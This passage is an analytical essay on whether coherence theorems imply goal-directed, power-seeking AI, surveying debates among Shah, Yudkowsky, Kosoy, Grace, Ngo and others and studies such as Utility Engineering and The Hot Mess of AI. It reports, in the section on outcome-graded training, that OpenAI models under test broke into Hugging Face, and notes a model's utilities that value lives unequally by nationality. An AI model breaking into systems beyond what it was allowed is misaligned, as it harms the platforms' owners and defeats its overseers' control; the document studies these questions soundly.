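Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of AI alignment, reviewed Shah's post for LessWrong's retrospective on 2018. She accepted his core argument but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed otherwise. She read Yudkowsky as saying only that if an agent is goal-directed, it must maximize expected utility. The essay's examples fit this reading, since Yudkowsky gives Robert and Alice their aims at the outset. Shah answered that readers come away from the essay and the talks believing the stronger claim, whether or not Yudkowsky meant it. Kosoy's reading defends Yudkowsky, but it also makes the essay less useful for predicting whether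 an AI will have goals, because the essay then assumes that it does.

Kosoy agreed that even her version implies little without further constraints on the utility function, but she thought what she calls instrumental reward functions would help. She had defined these in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) for agents that never perceive their reward directly and must estimate it through experiments. Such a reward is not a function of the agent's history of observations.

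Kosoy and Shah disagreed more about whether useful AI could do without goals. Shah's example was Google Maps, which plans routes well and has no tendency to acquire power. Kosoy thought this irrelevant because Google Maps works within a model that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system builds its own model of the world. She argued that any sufficiently good model would include the fact that resources are useful. That seems right, but an AI could know this without acting on it, as Shah's idle genius does. Kosoy's argument therefore also depends on her claim that protecting the world from dangerous AI will take systems that make and carry out long-term plans. That claim is a reason to expect people to build goal-directed AI, a possibility Shah had left open.

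Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but thinks it misses an important connection. To distinguish the twitching robot from an agent with goals, he proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as an expected utility maximizer. A program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the entire world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick whichever best satisfies a utility function that favours the robot's actual twitches, but it would be far longer and no more accurate. Most people, however, predict a chess program better by asking how they would try to win than by working through its code.

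By this measure, some utility functions really describe an agent and others are only bookkeeping. Fernandez also has a looser version, on which a system seems goal-directed to someone if treating it as a maximizer is their best way of predicting it. Shah objected to using this version in an argument about danger. He said many of his relatives can best predict their laptops by imagining that the laptops want things, yet they needn't worry about the laptops taking over. The objection is weaker against program length, which doesn't depend on how much the observer knows about computers. Another commenter saw a practical difficulty with both versions, which is that finding out whether a proposed AI is best described as a maximizer would require working out much of its behaviour, and by then one could probably tell directly whether it would deceive people. Fernandez expects most systems more intelligent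 than us to be best described as maximizers, which would supply the missing premise, but he left the argument for another post. Shah called Fernandez's reply compatible with his own.

A researcher who co-wrote the reward modelling paper suggested that physical limits might supply the argument. A table with a separate random action for every history soon becomes impossible to store, since with two possible observations per step, a hundred steps already need more than 10³⁰ entries. Real AI systems must therefore be much simpler than an arbitrary policy. This rules out Shah's random table, at least over long periods, but the twitching robot is simple to build and still has no goals.

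Other readers correctly said that Shah's construction fails if utility depends only on world-states and those states contain no log of past actions. If the robot's arm always springs back to where it was, and nothing else changes, then every sequence of twitches passes through the same states and gets the same score, so no utility function can favor the sequence left, right, right. If twitching also drains a battery, and charge has some value, the robot does worse by twitching than by keeping still. Shah doesn't dispute this. He asks why we should assume that an AI cares only about world-states, and says that anyone who gives a good reason has supplied the premise he was asking for. Ngo's examples of the book and the song suggest that the assumption is too strict.

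A commenter on Ngo's post proposed a less strict rule, under which two world-histories count as the same outcome if no optimizing process in our world is likely to care about the difference. The author can still want a thousand years of readers, but one random series of twitches counts the same as another, which rules out Shah's utility function. Ngo replied that if the argument relies on facts about which goals are likely, coherence contributes very little to it.

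John Wentworth thought coherence could contribute more than that. His example was a bacterium swimming in search of food. If we assume that its energy is limited and that it doesn't care how the energy is spent, coherence theorems make substantial predictions about how it will swim, which could turn out to be false. Shah agreed, and said he was targeting the abstract argument, in which we know only that a system is intelligent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise concedes that advanced AI need not be goal-directed, and Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues only for a pressure toward goal-directedness.

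## Whether training pushes AI systems towards coherence

Yudkowsky had already made a stronger claim than Grace's about the effect of training. He argues in the Arbital page *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* that whatever process makes an AI highly capable will also remove any incoherence that people could spot.

### Why optimized agents might look coherent

The traveller who spends $150 going round three cities doesn't need to know any decision theory to notice that the money is gone and try to change their ways. If the traveller is an AI, its programmers may notice first, since they don't want to pay for the taxis either. A training process that rewards results could fix the problem without anyone noticing it, because wasteful behaviour would score lower. Yudkowsky concludes that sufficiently strong and general optimization will tend to eliminate such behaviour if a better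 alternative takes little computation to find.

Perfect coherence takes a lot of computation. Yudkowsky's example is a theorem A and a lemma B that helps to prove it. A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. But an agent might give A a probability of 30%, then think about A and B together, see how B would help, and give the pair 40%. To avoid every slip like this, it would have to think of every useful lemma in advance. So Yudkowsky claims only that people won't be able to predict any large violation by an AI. His reason is that the AI can foresee any violation simple enough for a human to foresee, and that a violation is worth fixing if it does enough damage to matter. Shah argues more briefly in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that if we could notice the failures, so could the agent.

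However, an agent can notice an incoherence and leave it alone. Yudkowsky himself points out that removing a harmless incoherence might not be worth even a little computing power. Thornley's agents with preferential gaps seem to be an example. They violate Completeness but can avoid dominated strategies, so optimization that targets losses creates no pressure to fill the gaps.

Yudkowsky also describes a way to build a powerful AI without the optimization his argument needs. Someone might run a fixed set of algorithms on an enormous amount of computing power and prevent the resulting system from modifying itself or building other agents. Elsewhere he gave a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been under strong, general optimization pressure. He also allows that some undiscovered alternative to probability and utility may work better. For these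 reasons, he advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if an advanced AI turned out not to be coherent.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function, but thinks people draw too much from it. Forecasts about AI are probabilistic, and coherence could make some kinds of behaviour much more likely without ruling any out. She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent, since an observer may find a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour even when the agent's actual preferences and beliefs conflict.

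Her example is an assistant bot that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner ends up paying $6 a week for evenings only, when $5 would have bought a membership without that restriction. An observer could explain this by supposing that the bot enjoys talking to gym salespeople. But if the bot wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these wants differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

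The bot might reform itself, its makers might reform it because they want to save money too, or it might lose out to a more consistent competitor. Grace works through self-reform and expects the other two cases to be similar. In each case, the pressure comes from somebody or something responding to an incentive, which doesn't require having heard of a coherence theorem.

Grace then argues that making an agent's preferences coherent usually makes it more goal-directed. A creature that inconsistently trades one red ball for anywhere between 10 and 15 blue ones is more likely to settle on 12 than to start valuing one particular sequence of trades. It will then pursue much the same things as before with less waste, just as a company achieves more under one chief executive than under three who keep reversing each other's policies. Grace thinks very few real AI systems would end up like Shah's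 twitching robot, because they probably start out with ordinary aims such as money, points or clicks.

Grace avoids saying how strong the pressure is. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, although computers have sometimes quickly done things that took evolution far longer. An agent without anything like preferences may face no internal pressure to change. Neither does an agent with odd but consistent preferences, such as one that will give 15 blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and 10 on other days. Its owner may still want to change it, for example if they have just refused to buy a red ball for $13 and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Grace is also unsure whether a truly incoherent creature should, by its own lights, want to reform. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* is more sceptical, arguing that no human or other animal is strongly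 coherent and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce an AI that is.

In the comments on Grace's post, Ngo objected that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to maximize expected utility. Grace had moved the question from behaviour to internal preferences, but she then described a preference as a tendency to favour some outcomes over others, which is behaviour again. Ngo compared utility to the health points of characters in games, who die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, but it would be unclear what we could learn from them about real people.

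Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought such theorems could still be valuable. In his view, showing that doctors should treat patients as if each had a certain number of health points would be real progress, even without a definition of damage. Ngo agreed that a number might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but he would not want anyone to design an artificial liver by trying to give it the most health points. He thought people make the same mistake when they use utilities to reason about how an advanced AI will work inside.

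Grace partly answers this with an example of two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, and the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple's conflict is real and will probably affect where that car goes. The example works because we already know how to identify the two people and what each of them wants. In a neural network, we would first have to find the parts that conflict.

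Shah replied that Grace had mistaken his target. He thinks her argument works if an AI already cares about reasonably simple things. But intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that, and he wasn't sure that GPT-3, then a leading language model, cared about anything. Grace suggested separating weak goals, which drive an agent toward something at least some of the time, from strong goals, which an agent pursues consistently and effectively. Coherence might turn weak goals into strong ones, but the origin of the weak goals needs a separate argument. Shah agreed, and neither of them claimed to know how strong the effect was. In the summary she then wrote for AI Impacts, Grace therefore claimed only a "non-zero pressure", provided that a system already has some minimal goal-directedness.

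### Training that grades outcomes

The dispute resumed in the comments under Shah's post after OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. One commenter argued that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice, because almost any reinforcement learning environment that scores later outcomes will score circular strategies lower, and natural selection does something similar to organisms. The commenter accepted that an AI could in theory have a preference over world-histories that favours circular trades, but thought that training would remove it and that AI systems full of such preferences would have been too disorganized to carry out the break-in.

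Training an AI system to maximise a score tends to remove behaviour that lowers the score, whereas Yudkowsky's essay is about losses by the agent's own standards. The two coincide only if the agent has come to care about what its designers reward. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for each parcel and loses 1 for every minute it takes. If it drives a three-minute lap of the car park on the way, it loses 3 points per parcel, and training will tend to remove the lap. If it drives the lap while waiting for a door to open, its score is unaffected, so training does not discourage the lap. Similarly, if the robot has money that the scoring ignores, training does not discourage it from wasting that money, even if the robot cares about the loss.

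Another commenter replied that one must explain why an AI cares about outcomes before inferring that a highly competent AI will do dangerous things such as seizing resources. Training that grades outcomes is a good explanation, but it is a fact about how people build AI, and coherence doesn't imply it. The same commenter strongly expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, partly because developers already train models on tasks whose results a computer can check. But no theorem proves that it must, so developers might find a way to build a different kind of AI. This reply seems correct, and it leaves little disagreement about what ordinary training is likely to produce.

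### Whether language models' choices fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' stated preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first.

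Since the answers varied, the researchers treated each outcome's utility as a random quantity with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 84% of the time. It can't fit a model that usually prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, because the three averages would have to go round in a circle.

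The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. The researchers also tested gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared the utility a model's choices implied for a gamble with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes, and the gap shrank as models became more capable. The same was true when models had to estimate the odds themselves, as with the result of a future election.

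These tests come fairly close to the conditions behind expected utility, but they don't test whether a model avoids losses, because the models were choosing between hypothetical outcomes and had nothing to trade or lose. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility a little over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities predict more than answers to forced choices, though they leave many answers unexplained.

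Completeness is harder to test this way, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't say that it has no preference. The researchers instead measured decisiveness, which is how consistently a model answers the same comparison, and found that larger models were more decisive. But decisiveness can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. That would take a test like Thornley's, which adds a dollar to one option. The formula can also hide a gap by giving both outcomes a large variance, so that the extra dollar barely changes the predicted choice.

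One finding even points away from coherence over time. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different amount after a delay of up to five years. The more capable the model, the better its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Humans tend to discount the future in the same way, which can lead them to reverse their plans. Suppose an agent divides any sum by 1 + 0.1 × the number of months it must wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in three months, which is worth only about $923 to it. But if both payments are a year further off, they are worth about $455 and $480, so it prefers the $1,200. It might pay a penny to swap the smaller sum for the larger and, a year later, another penny to swap back. Mazeika and colleagues took the curve as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the long term. They inferred it from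 hypothetical choices made at one time, so it doesn't show that the models would really reverse their choices as the payments drew nearer.

The researchers also trained simple statistical probes to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and the probes worked better on larger models. This partly addresses Ngo's complaint that nobody can identify preferences independently of behaviour, although a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the model's choices.

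None of this shows that pressure to avoid losses made the models coherent. Larger models also had more similar utilities to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlap in their training text. That text might also explain the coherence, since people's writing contains fairly stable views about which outcomes are better, and a larger model may reproduce those views more reliably. Whatever the cause, the resulting values can be objectionable. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

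### Mistakes that change from one attempt to the next

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. The idea goes back to a 2023 survey by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, in which respondents tended to judge more intelligent animals, humans, organizations and AI models less coherent.

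They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time has no bias and a variance of 4. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1, although both have an average squared error of 4.

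The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer attempts also had higher error-incoherence than shorter attempts at the same question, with similar accuracy, so the rise doesn't seem to come only from harder questions needing more reasoning.

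The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks made smaller errors, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased. The networks seemed to learn where to go before they learned to follow a long path reliably.

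The researchers concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (February 2026) that error-incoherence can't support this conclusion because it is a ratio. A superhuman AI that almost never fails could still have very high error-incoherence if its few failures varied, and a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has none. RobertM also thought the researchers had emphasized the wrong results, since larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most experiments. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the results could plausibly have an explanation unrelated to the models.

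Members of the research team conceded part of this in the comments on RobertM's post. One said that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. Another apologized for the accompanying blog post, which the team wrote hastily and has since revised. He maintained that the result about task length was extremely robust, but called the relationship with model size complex. The result about length seems better supported. The models all date from 2025, so neither result can safely be extended to much more capable systems.

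Error-incoherence is different from the incoherence Yudkowsky's essay discusses. An agent that takes the same $150 taxi ride round three cities every day is the standard example of incoherent preferences, but Hägele and colleagues' measure would count it as perfectly consistent because its behaviour has no variance. An agent that is indifferent between two answers and picks one at random may be coherent in Yudkowsky's sense and still have high variance. The measure also compares separate attempts at a task, so it doesn't show how an AI behaves within a single attempt. An AI that skilfully pursued a different harmful goal on each run would be dangerous every time, even though its failures would vary a great deal.

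RobertM and the team also disagreed about what AI companies are training for. RobertM pointed out that the companies are working hard to build systems that can solve very difficult problems over long periods, and expected this to produce coherent optimizers. A team member answered that the companies are trying to reduce every kind of error, and are not putting meaningful pressure on how the remaining errors divide between bias and variance. This answers the claim about the ratio of bias to variance, but an AI still has to keep its plans consistent to finish a long project, so companies that want such projects done have a reason to remove the inconsistencies that get in the way.

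AI systems may have little reason to remove their remaining inconsistencies. Another commenter on the post observed that an AI has limited effort and may gain more by doing its work than by making its preferences consistent. If resolving a conflict would take a week and save an hour a year, even a very capable agent could sensibly leave it alone.
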